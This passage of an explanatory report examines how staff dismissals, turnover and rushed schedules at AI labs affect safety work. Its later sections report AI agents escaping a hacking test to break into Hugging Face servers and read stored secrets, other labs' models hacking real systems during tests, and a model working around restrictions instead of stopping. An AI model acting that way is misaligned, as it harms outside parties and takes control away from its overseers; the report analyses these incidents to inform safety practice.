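After a public outcry, OpenAI said it had voided these terms for all current and former employees. It told senators that summer that it would not enforce them, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

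Some staff also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's agreements could penalise people who took concerns to federal regulators. NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations* reports that the agreements allegedly breached the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial wrongdoing. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley asked for the agreements in August 2024, and that OpenAI had not yet supplied them to his staff.

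These agreements make it hard to tell whether disputed dismissals are becoming more common. Someone whom OpenAI fired in 2022 or 2023 might have had to choose between complaining and keeping their shares, and most people would have kept the shares. There have been more public disputes since 2024, which could be because OpenAI fires more critics or just because more of them are free to talk.

### What fast dismissal adds

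These cases differ from "fire fast" in the usual sense of dismissing weak newcomers. OpenAI spent weeks investigating before it fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and xAI had promoted Kim. They resemble fast dismissals only in that they ended with a short meeting and, by the employees' accounts, no written reasons.

When a company routinely dismisses people without written reasons, outsiders find it harder to judge whether a particular dismissal was a pretext. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a dismissal is a pretext, and that a company with something to hide would withhold written reasons nine times in ten. If the company withholds reasons in only two out of ten genuine dismissals, its silence raises the chance of a pretext to 53 percent. If it withholds them nine times in ten whatever has happened, the chance stays at 20 percent. A habit of abrupt, unexplained dismissal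 therefore makes it easier for a manager to remove a critic without raising suspicion, and harder for an honest manager to show good faith.

A public accusation of leaking could ruin a researcher's career, and the company might face a defamation suit if the accusation turned out to be wrong. These are reasons for a company to say little in public, but they don't explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the three a written explanation in private.

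The facts that would settle each case are fairly narrow:

| Case | Company's stated reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Mishandled sensitive information | Their messages to Greenblatt, and OpenAI's record of what it had authorised |
| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | The same | Logs of the executive's inbox, her request to remove her access, and her report of the mistake |
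| Policy executive, OpenAI, 2026 | Discrimination | The date and content of the complaint against her, and who began it |
| Kim, xAI, 2025 | None made public | Ba's messages in the days before the meeting, and any earlier criticism of Kim's work |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Leaking | The brainstorming document, and whether colleagues shared similar ones without punishment |

Kim has the best chance of getting evidence, because a lawsuit can force xAI to hand over internal messages, though a settlement would probably keep them private. Some of the evidence about Korbak and Balesni may no longer exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and he may be right, but an innocent person who uses them can't prove what they didn't send. OpenAI would also have difficulty proving what was sent, unless it found copies elsewhere.

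Balesni has suggested another explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and too little sleep after a difficult summer. That is plausible, because OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack and a damaging leak, and it suspected an outsider who had been in touch with both men for legitimate reasons. Tired people under pressure could have mistaken those contacts for a conspiracy without meaning to silence anyone.

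### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that they will not tell auditors what is going on. OpenAI says that its staff argue about safety every day, often in highly critical terms. Nobody has surveyed the staff, and neither side is well placed to know how common this fear is. Korbak and Wang have a grievance and hear mostly from people who sympathise with them, while frightened employees are unlikely to confide in OpenAI's managers.

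Even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing all three, their colleagues could reasonably be afraid. They know that it dismissed METR's contact after he talked to METR, but they do not know which rule he broke, so they cannot tell how to avoid being fired too. Being too trusting is also much riskier for them than being too cautious. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the firings were justified might say something to an auditor and lose a job and millions of dollars in unvested shares. A researcher who stays quiet because they wrongly assume the firings were unjustified misses only a conversation, although the public may miss a warning.

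The new assessments will depend on such conversations. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to disclose the refusal. A nervous employee could easily conclude that talking isn't worth the risk.

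Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. It would take OpenAI very little effort to write a page stating whom staff can talk to, on which app and about which subjects. The next dismissal of this kind would then be much easier to judge, because colleagues could check the company's accusation against a rule they had all read.

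## How can losing people harm safety work?

When OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, it lost its main technical contact for METR. A successor could take over his files and correspondence, but people seldom write down what seems obvious to anyone doing the job. Someone who has run a safety test for two years knows, for example, which alarms usually turn out to be false, which attacks the team has already tried, and why it set the pass mark where it did.

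A departure can also stall a long project, and the remaining staff have to find and train a replacement. The harm depends heavily on how many other people could do the same work.

### Three people who know one system

Suppose only three people at a lab understand its system for testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the lab keeps 67 percent of its staff for two years, as OpenAI did by SignalFire's estimate, the chance that all three stay that long is 0.67³, or 30 percent. At Anthropic's rate of 80 percent, it is 51 percent.

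If a system has three experts, losing one is usually manageable because the other two can teach a successor. The chance of losing all three within two years is 0.33³, or 3.6 percent, at 67 percent retention, and 0.8 percent at 80 percent retention. A lab with 50 such systems, each with different experts, could expect to lose every expert on about two of them in that time at the lower rate, and on fewer than one at the higher rate.

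This arithmetic assumes that the three people leave or stay independently, but colleagues often leave together. A founder takes friends along, or a group resigns over the same decision. Sima Sajjadiani, who co-wrote a study of departures, told Fortune (2023) that when high performers quit, other high performers become more likely to quit too, more so than weaker colleagues.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one event, such as their manager founding a startup, makes all three people leave at once, while each person's overall chance of leaving stays the same as before.

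| | 67% retention | 80% retention |
|---|---|---|
| All three stay, if they decide independently | 30% | 51% |
| All three leave, if they decide independently | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| All three stay, with a 10% chance of a joint exit | 37% | 63% |
| All three leave, with a 10% chance of a joint exit | 11.5% | 10.1% |

The risk of losing everybody triples at the first lab and rises more than tenfold at the second. Good retention now hardly helps, because nearly all the risk comes from all three leaving together. The 10 percent figure is invented, and a company with contented staff may well have fewer group departures. But the example suggests teaching the system to a fourth person as a simple precaution, ideally someone in a different team, who is unlikely to leave with the other three.

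Some safety projects depend on one person. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports on interviews held in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on making AI fair and accountable. Fourteen of them did this work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers alongside their official jobs. Some had left their employers by October 2020. The interviews predate today's large safety teams at the labs, and most of these people worked on bias rather than dangerous abilities. Still, at a company that keeps 67 percent of its staff for two years, a lone expert has a one in three chance of being gone by the end of that time.

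### Departures and software faults

The best measurements of lost knowledge come from ordinary software, where researchers can match records of who wrote each piece of code with faults that later appeared in it.

In 2010 Audris Mockus studied a large telephone-switching program at Avaya, a telecommunications company. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reports that recent departures were associated with a higher probability of customers reporting faults. Newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they started on simple tasks. Organisational changes accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although the code's technical complexity mattered more. That figure includes changes other than departures, so it overstates the effect of departures alone.

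A repeat of this study on Google's Chrome browser, *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015), found the opposite. Parts of Chrome where more developers had left or joined, relative to the number sharing the code, had fewer faults after release, which the researchers called unexpected. Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, whereas Chrome was quickly gaining users and developers. A growing project can replace people promptly, and perhaps those who left Chrome had contributed little. The statistics may also be fragile, because code that many people share tends to lose more of them and to have more faults, so the result depends on how researchers separate the effects of turnover and team size.

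Fast-growing labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic look more like Chrome in this respect. Meta in 2026 looks more like Avaya, after dismissing a tenth of its staff and drafting thousands of others into a new unit.

In a much larger study, *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which of Windows Vista's 3,404 compiled program files would fail in the first six months after release. The files were built from more than 50 million lines of code. The researchers used eight measures of how Microsoft had organised the work. One was the number of engineers who had edited a file and then left the company. Others included how many engineers and departments had edited the file, and whether one manager's group had done most of the work. They fitted a formula to two-thirds of the files, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with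 50 random splits.

About 86 percent of the files that the formula marked as likely to fail did so, and it identified 84 percent of all the files that failed. The best formula based on the code itself, which measured how much programmers had changed it, scored 79 and 80 percent on the same two measures. All eight organisational measures improved the prediction, so counting departures helped, but the combined formula can't show how much. Files that many departments edit may also be more difficult, and would then fail more often however the company was organised.

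Nagappan and colleagues also found that 31 engineers worked on a typical file from an earlier version of Windows during Vista's development, and only two of them had worked on the same file for Windows Server 2003. It is therefore normal in large software projects, even at an established company like Microsoft, for few of the engineers working on a file to have experience with it.

### Counting lost knowledge

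In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) measured the loss of knowledge directly, without waiting for faults. They studied Chrome and a project at Avaya, and assumed that the last person to edit a line of code is the one who understands it. They counted a file as abandoned once the people responsible for at least 90 percent of its lines had left. They then borrowed a method that risk managers use to estimate how much money a bank might lose in an unusually bad period.

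The losses varied widely from quarter to quarter. According to Rigby and colleagues' slides, the Avaya project lost a median of 130 files a quarter and an average of 209. In the worst 5 percent of quarters, it lost an average of 797 files, almost four times the overall average, so someone who planned for an average quarter would be badly unprepared for one of these.

Nassif and Robillard point out in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* that the Avaya figures cover only eight quarters. Rigby and colleagues drew a curve through those eight points to estimate the "worst 5 percent." Nassif and Robillard therefore repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including the one behind Chrome. They also found many small losses and a few huge ones, some of them worse than those in the first study. Abandoned files often stayed abandoned for a long time.

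Rigby and colleagues also found that simple estimates of a project's "truck factor", the number of people who would have to leave before the work stalled, exaggerate the danger. This is because people did not leave at random, and those who had contributed most seemed less likely to go. AI labs can't count on this pattern, because their rivals try hardest to recruit the people who have contributed most.

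A safety test that nobody understands may be more dangerous than an abandoned file in a browser's code, because users complain when a browser breaks. If a test has stopped detecting the behaviour it was meant to find, the model will pass, and nobody outside the team will have a reason to question the result.

### Projects that stop halfway

A half-finished study of whether a model deceives its developers may produce no answer, while a half-finished program is sometimes useful. If a researcher leads an 18-month project, the chance that they leave before it ends is about 26 percent at OpenAI's retention rate and about 15 percent at Anthropic's. A colleague may be able to finish the project, though probably later and after repeating some of the early work.

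Reorganisation can threaten long projects more than resignations do. OpenAI's Superalignment safety team lasted less than a year and its Mission Alignment safety team lasted 16 months, so neither could have finished an 18-month project, even one begun on the day the team was founded.

Frequent reorganisation is a theme of *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One of them had three managers during a three-month internship and could not find out what the company had already tried, so he risked repeating it. Interns are the least likely to know whom to ask, but several other interviewees also mentioned constant changes of team. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who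 agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk.

The interviews also show how much ethics staff depended on personal standing. Most had no authority to stop a launch, so they had to persuade people who did. One found out who had the most influence on a product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. A third described having to contact engineers often enough to get something done, but not so often that they lost patience.

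Safety staff need months to build trust with engineers, and a successor cannot inherit it. Reorganising the product team can also destroy it, even if everyone on the safety side stays. Formal power would make safety staff less dependent on goodwill. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held on their early findings, participants recommended that people at several levels of a company should have a veto. If safety staff can block a launch, they keep their influence even when the colleague who was on good terms with the engineers leaves.

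### Training newcomers

Replacing people takes time from those who stay. If a team of ten experienced testers hired 20 people over a year, and each newcomer needed a fifth of an experienced colleague's time for the first six months, training would take two person-years, or a fifth of the experienced testers' time for a year.

Firing quickly increases the time spent on training. If the team works like Chai at its strictest and loses half of its new hires after three months, it has to hire 40 people to keep 20. Training the 20 who fail takes another person-year of experienced colleagues' time and produces nothing lasting. Three of the ten experienced testers are then, in effect, teaching full time.

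Growth can still be worthwhile, since after a year the team has 30 people instead of ten. The danger is that the lab may have to judge a new model before then, with a team that can do only as much work as seven experienced testers. The same problem is behind the old software rule that adding programmers to a project often slows it down. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) cite that rule in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an analysis of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, but argue that AI companies tend to prize speed and novelty.

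### Judging work that finds nothing

A manager can learn little about a safety tester from a three-month review. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw. A good tester finds it 80 percent of the time and a weak tester 20 percent of the time. If each tests two models before the review, 85 percent of the good testers and 96 percent of the weak ones will have found nothing. A manager who dismissed everyone who had found nothing would lose most of the good testers.

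After 16 models, which might take two years, only 26 percent of the good testers would still have found nothing, compared with 72 percent of the weak ones. By then a manager can tell good testers from weak ones fairly well, but a company that expects a decision within three months will have to make it long before that.

A company could assess testers faster by giving them models with deliberately planted flaws and counting how many they find. With ten planted flaws, a good tester would find about eight and a weak one about two, so a few weeks would be enough to tell them apart. The method works only for flaws that someone has already thought of, so it may miss researchers who are good at imagining new kinds.

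The interview studies suggest that ordinary performance reviews were poor at recognising this work. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said one of their biggest challenges was the lack of measures that captured its real effect. Volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations. The intern with three managers had to prove that a platform's harm would cost the company more money than slowing the platform down, and he never saw strong enough evidence. Product teams, meanwhile, had revenue and user targets that anyone could check each quarter.

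Performance reviews that can lead to firing influence what people work on, even if nobody loses a job. A researcher with six months to impress a manager has good reason to choose a project that will produce a striking chart before then. Over time, a lab may end up with many quick tests for known problems and few people working on problems that take years to solve.

### Fear of bringing bad news

The firings at OpenAI gave colleagues reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders, and that caution can also affect what they tell their own managers.

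Kroll and colleagues describe how staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates would badly hurt the bank. The bank changed the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. Its risk staff were competent but lacked the standing to make anyone act on what they found.

Companies can't easily replace a real critic by appointing an official one. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers assigned a group member to argue against the majority. These devil's advocates had little effect when the others knew that the dissent was not sincere. A lab that loses its most stubborn safety researcher and gives the job of objecting to a more agreeable colleague may therefore lose most of the value of the role. The same paper dismisses worries about hypothetical future AI as a distraction, a view that many safety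 researchers at the labs would reject, but its argument about dissent applies whichever danger the critic is worried about.

People also leave out of fear. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started the AI ethics work at his former company. He left because he expected that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with no protection.

High turnover can also change what a team considers normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA came to accept space shuttle faults that had not caused a disaster. A newcomer who sees the same warning in every test report may assume that it has always been there and that someone has checked it. A colleague who remembers when it first appeared would not make that mistake. But newcomers can also have the opposite effect, because they sometimes ask about things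 that everyone else has stopped noticing.

### Long hours

Much of what economists know about very long working weeks comes from British munitions factories during the First World War. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) analysed 122 weekly records of output and hours for four groups of workers, most of them women, from about 1916. Most munition workers earned a fixed sum per piece, so their employers counted output carefully.

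Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and total output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced hardly more than those who worked 56. For the same number of weekly hours, working on Sunday reduced output by about 10 percent. Pencavel estimated that a 48-hour week with Sunday off yielded slightly more than a 70-hour week without a day of rest.

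Pencavel thinks the harm may be greater than the data show, because they leave out workers who were too ill to come in. But the sample is small, few of the weeks were longer than 63 hours, and none was longer than 72.5, well short of a 90-hour sprint. Making shells is also very different from research, where tired people may make worse judgements long before they slow down.

The effect of fatigue on safety work should be judged by mistakes, which Pencavel's data do not cover. The factory could see when tired munitions workers made fewer shells, but a tired tester may run just as many tests as usual and miss a strange answer in one. Kroll and colleagues describe how operators at Chernobyl delayed a planned safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognise the hazard that the delay had created.

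Fatigue may also carry over from one week to the next. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel used the munitions data to examine whether a long week leaves too little time to recover and so makes the next week's work worse. If this happens at a lab, testers who rush to finish evaluating one model will start on the next one tired.

Exhaustion eventually leads to turnover. *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022) reports that Margaret Mitchell, whom Google later fired as co-leader of its Ethical AI team, had "regular breakdowns" after two years there and took medical leave. A consultant told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in teams like Mitchell's. A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed also described stress. This does not show that safety staff burn out more than colleagues on other teams, since Hieu Pham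 and many others at the labs did not work on safety.

### What happened after X cut its safety staff

The clearest before-and-after figures for a large cut to safety staff come from the social network Twitter, now called X. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed much of its workforce. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, then used its legal powers to demand figures from the company and published them in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

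| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, including contractors | 2,720 | 2,356 | −13% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for public posts and from 16 to 28 hours for private messages. The slower response to private messages matters more, because X had no automatic tools for finding hate in them and relied entirely on user reports.

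Daily reports of hateful conduct from users in Australia also rose 23 percent after the takeover, with about 865,000 reports in the nine months before it and 830,000 in the seven months after. Even an unchanged staff might have slowed down under that load. X had also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently counting only Australian ones, without giving them extra scrutiny. X had banned 194 of them for hateful conduct. Musk's reinstatement policy may therefore have increased the workload while he was cutting staff.

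The figures come from X, which at first failed to answer questions from the regulator, eSafety, properly. X upheld 0.86 percent of hate reports before the takeover and 0.75 percent after it, and eSafety saw no significant difference in how the company treated them. The system did not stop working within seven months, even though X lost four-fifths of its safety engineers, probably because software keeps running for some time after its builders leave. Problems caused by neglected maintenance might take longer to appear.

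An AI lab would find it harder to see the effect of a similar cut. Anyone with access to X's complaint queue can measure how fast it moves, but a lab has no similar record of the dangerous abilities it failed to look for.

### When turnover helps

Companies can guard against some of the harm. Wilson (2021) notes in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* that programmers spread knowledge by working in pairs and reviewing one another's code, although this helps less if several people leave at once. Rigby and colleagues found that having successors in place reduced the expected loss of knowledge by up to 15 percent. Their method for suggesting a successor picked the right person 34 to 48 percent of the time. These gains are modest, so documentation and planning replace only part of what a person knows.

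Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies for *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* and concluded that remedies for knowledge loss have to suit the circumstances. Writing everything down makes sense for a test that a lab will run on each new model for years, but much less sense for an experiment that will be out of date in a month. Sprints discourage documentation either way, because it is the easiest task to postpone when a launch is near.

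New people also bring skills and ideas. When Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to run OpenAI's Preparedness team, OpenAI gained someone who had seen how a rival handles the same dangers. Jan Leike took his knowledge of alignment from OpenAI to Anthropic. When a safety researcher changes labs, the public loses much less than the old lab does, and may even gain if good methods spread. The contracts that reportedly keep some DeepMind researchers idle for up to a year therefore do the public more harm than an ordinary resignation, since nobody benefits from the researchers' work in the meantime.

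Some teams should close, for example because they have answered their question, duplicate another team's work, or run a test that new models now pass so easily that the results are falsely reassuring. Keeping such a team together just to keep turnover low would waste the skills of people who are hard to find. Closing a team does harm when the company hasn't decided what will happen to its work. Before closing one, the company can list every test and unfinished study the team is responsible for, and either give each to a named person who has time for it or record why it is stopping.

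## Have pace and turnover made AI systems less safe?

David Robinson says that OpenAI's pace has made its systems less safe, and he was well placed to judge. In three and a half years there, he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the preparedness framework, the company's policy on models with dangerous abilities. He gave his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in October 2026, just after resigning.

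### Trial and error

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson grants that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but he objects that a company can only learn this way if things keep going wrong, and that each mistake can do more damage as the models become more capable.

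The disagreement is partly about whether safety improves as fast as the models become more dangerous. If each new generation of models could do three times as much harm as the last when something fails, a company would have to cut the chance of failure by two-thirds every generation to keep the expected harm level. If its fixes only halve that chance, the expected harm grows by half each generation and is more than seven times as high after five. These numbers are invented, but Robinson evidently thinks OpenAI's safety work is falling behind. He wrote that AI's abilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to align them.

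He wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. If a company has three checks that fail separately, and each misses a serious flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But a deadline weakens every check at once. If one launch in 20 is so rushed that none of the three checks works properly, the flaw gets through about one time in 20.

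Mint quotes Robinson asking for two changes. He said AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take enough care. He did not blame his former colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working, or say that too many of them had left.

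OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside testers, tightening security in its research systems and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The reply describes what the company does after it notices a danger, so it only partly answers Robinson, who worried that a hurried company would notice dangers too late.

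Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares some of Robinson's worry, and he isn't defending a decision to resign. In September 2026 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki was warning about the near future, whereas Robinson thinks OpenAI is already failing.

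### The attack on Hugging Face

Robinson's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its most advanced models could hack and the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part over six days, far more than the one or two first assumed, according to a METR investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

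This happened during testing rather than after a release, but OpenAI seems to have taken a similar approach to its test environments, fixing problems after they occurred. One employee told TIME that models had escaped from test environments before and that the company tried to close the gap each time, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The employee added that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do.

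Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say that no new precautions followed. This account comes from *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), which draws on messages that The New York Times had seen.

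That exchange is the strongest public evidence that speed made an AI lab's systems less safe, because it does not depend on anyone's memory and the executives themselves gave the release date as their reason. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but it would probably have shortened it. According to The Decoder, citing Reuters, the models first tried to get out on 9 July, and OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their own logs only on the weekend of 18 July. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many tests at once, which moved so fast and produced so much data that staff sometimes could not keep up.

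The attack provides much less evidence about turnover. According to OpenAI's official report, covered in Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, some staff had noticed warning signs in May, but the people who dealt with an outage in July did not know about them. Losing experienced staff can cause this, but so can growing quickly while keeping teams' work secret from one another, even if everybody stays. To blame turnover, we would need evidence that someone who had seen the signs in May was gone by July, and no published account mentions such a person. The executives also dismissed the employees' warnings before the safety teams merged in July, so the merger can't explain that decision.

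Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the AI security firm Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what you would expect from a lab that had "scaled at a blistering pace" and cared more about beating competitors than about security. His company sells protection against such failures, but other researchers had found separate flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and users' chats, and they say OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. Problems in so many places suggest that OpenAI built its systems in a hurry, though a stable staff under the same deadlines might have built them just as badly.

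### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By early October it had cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model failed the company's own safety tests. According to The News International, the company also stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 organisations about rogue agents.

OpenAI had already reorganised its safety teams and lost several of their leaders when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The remaining staff still found a serious problem, and their leaders acted on it despite the cost. If the departures had disabled the company's safety checks, the model would probably have gone on sale.

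One cancelled launch is modest evidence, however. Suppose a strong testing team would have found this flaw 80 percent of the time and a weakened one 40 percent of the time. If you had thought OpenAI's team was equally likely to be strong or weakened, the discovery should raise your confidence that it is strong from 50 percent to only 67 percent. You would need several more results like this, or a test with planted flaws, to be reasonably sure. The company was also still under unusual scrutiny after the attack.

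OpenAI's schedule was still fast, since the cancelled version was due to launch only weeks after the last one. Robinson could reasonably say that the tests worked that time, but that a company shouldn't depend on finding a serious flaw so close to a launch.

### Grok's failures

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has failed in public more embarrassingly than its rivals. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on X, and by early 2026 people were using it to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. For most of 2025 xAI had only two or three people working to prevent major harms, so the connection looks obvious.

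Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who was working on safety at OpenAI, called one release of Grok "utterly reckless", according to The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*. He objected that xAI had published neither a system card nor thorough safety evaluations. Barak worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether the documents existed. Publishing them would have forced xAI to run the tests or admit that it hadn't, though doing so wouldn't have fixed Grok.

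Grok is therefore fairly good evidence that a lab with almost no safety staff will have more failures, but poor evidence about turnover, because the team was tiny before anyone left. The posts about Hitler appeared more than six months before former employees said that the team was gone. Employees had also warned about the sexualised images and xAI had not acted, so a lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem there. If Musk regarded safety work as censorship, as one former employee said, he might have ignored even a bigger team that nobody left.

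### The lab that keeps its people

Anthropic kept 80 percent of its early hires for two years, the highest rate among the labs that SignalFire measured. If staff turnover were the main cause of unsafe AI, Anthropic's models should have behaved noticeably better in testing than other companies' models.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both admitted that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and Google has disclosed similar cases. All four companies with a published retention rate, from 64 percent at Meta to 80 percent at Anthropic, have therefore had models escape from tests and attack outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic also reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites, during evaluations and internal use. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it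 should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The four companies' failures may still differ in number and seriousness. Frenkel and colleagues reported that OpenAI's models were involved in the largest number of known incidents, and that experts considered them the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, told them that this was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", which he blamed on very bad security and sloppy training.

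Counting incidents is a bad way to rank labs by safety, because a company that looks harder will find more. Suppose one lab's models misbehave 20 times in a year and it notices 30 percent of the cases, while another lab's models misbehave ten times and it notices 80 percent. The first will report six incidents and the second eight, so the more dangerous lab will look safer. Losing its best investigators could even lower a company's count.

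Anthropic's fast growth also weakens the comparison, because a lab that keeps almost all its staff can still have many of its tests run by new hires who have never seen a test go wrong.

### Safety scores

An independent study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores roughly measure how close the labs were to Robinson's ideal a year before he wrote.

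Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

The companies scored lowest on safeguards that might help people resist a deadline. More than half scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" in their passages on pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a launch. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without explaining why. If a policy leaves these things open, the outcome depends heavily on who makes the decision, and at a lab with high turnover those people will keep changing.

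Anthropic ranked first for both retention and its safety policy, but both results are limited. Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had written down certain commitments, not how good those commitments were, and warn that practice may differ. Anthropic got 75 percent for describing an executive risk officer, for example, but that score doesn't show whether the officer has ever stopped anything. The retention figure covers fewer than a hundred people who joined by early 2023.

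Even perfect data on these companies would not settle whether turnover affects safety, because there are so few of them. If retention and safety were unrelated, there would still be a one in four chance that the company with the best retention among SignalFire's four also had the best safety score, and a one in 24 chance that the two rankings matched completely. The companies also differ in age, size, pay, growth and how much their founders care about safety, and any of these could affect both retention and safety. For example, the Anthropic founders' concern for safety could have both attracted loyal staff and led them to write a careful policy, without either one causing the other.

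The labs themselves could get much better evidence. Each runs hundreds of tests on many models, and knows who designed every test, who has left since, and which flaws turned up later. Microsoft's researchers could link staffing to faults in Windows because they had 3,404 files to compare. A lab could compare its tests in a similar way, and include how many days the testers had for each.

### Speed or turnover?

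Rushed testing and staff turnover are separate problems with different remedies. A lab could keep all its staff and still give its testers too little time, or test thoroughly while its experts resign. Retention bonuses won't help if deadlines are too short, and a later launch won't replace the only person who understands a test.

Ten testers who have four weeks with a model can do 40 person-weeks of work. If the team lost people at OpenAI's yearly rate of 18 percent and replaced nobody, it could do about 33 after a year. Keeping all ten testers but halving their time to two weeks would leave only 20. By this measure, the schedule matters far more than ordinary turnover, since a lab would have to lose half of its testers to do as much damage as halving their time. This calculation leaves out expertise, so it understates the harm when the tester who leaves is the only one who knows what a strange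 result means.

The documented cases fit this rough picture. OpenAI's executives rejected better monitoring because of a release date, and Robinson and Saxe both complained about haste. No comparable document ties a particular failure to a particular departure.

OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may be the first test of how suddenly losing a few people affects safety. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published after being fired, that Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore lost two people in a single afternoon who knew a lot about its most urgent safety problems. But they were fired nearly three months after the attack, and after the GPT-6.1 Astra tests, so their absence can't have caused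 any of the failures described here. Any harm it does will show up later, and possibly not in public.

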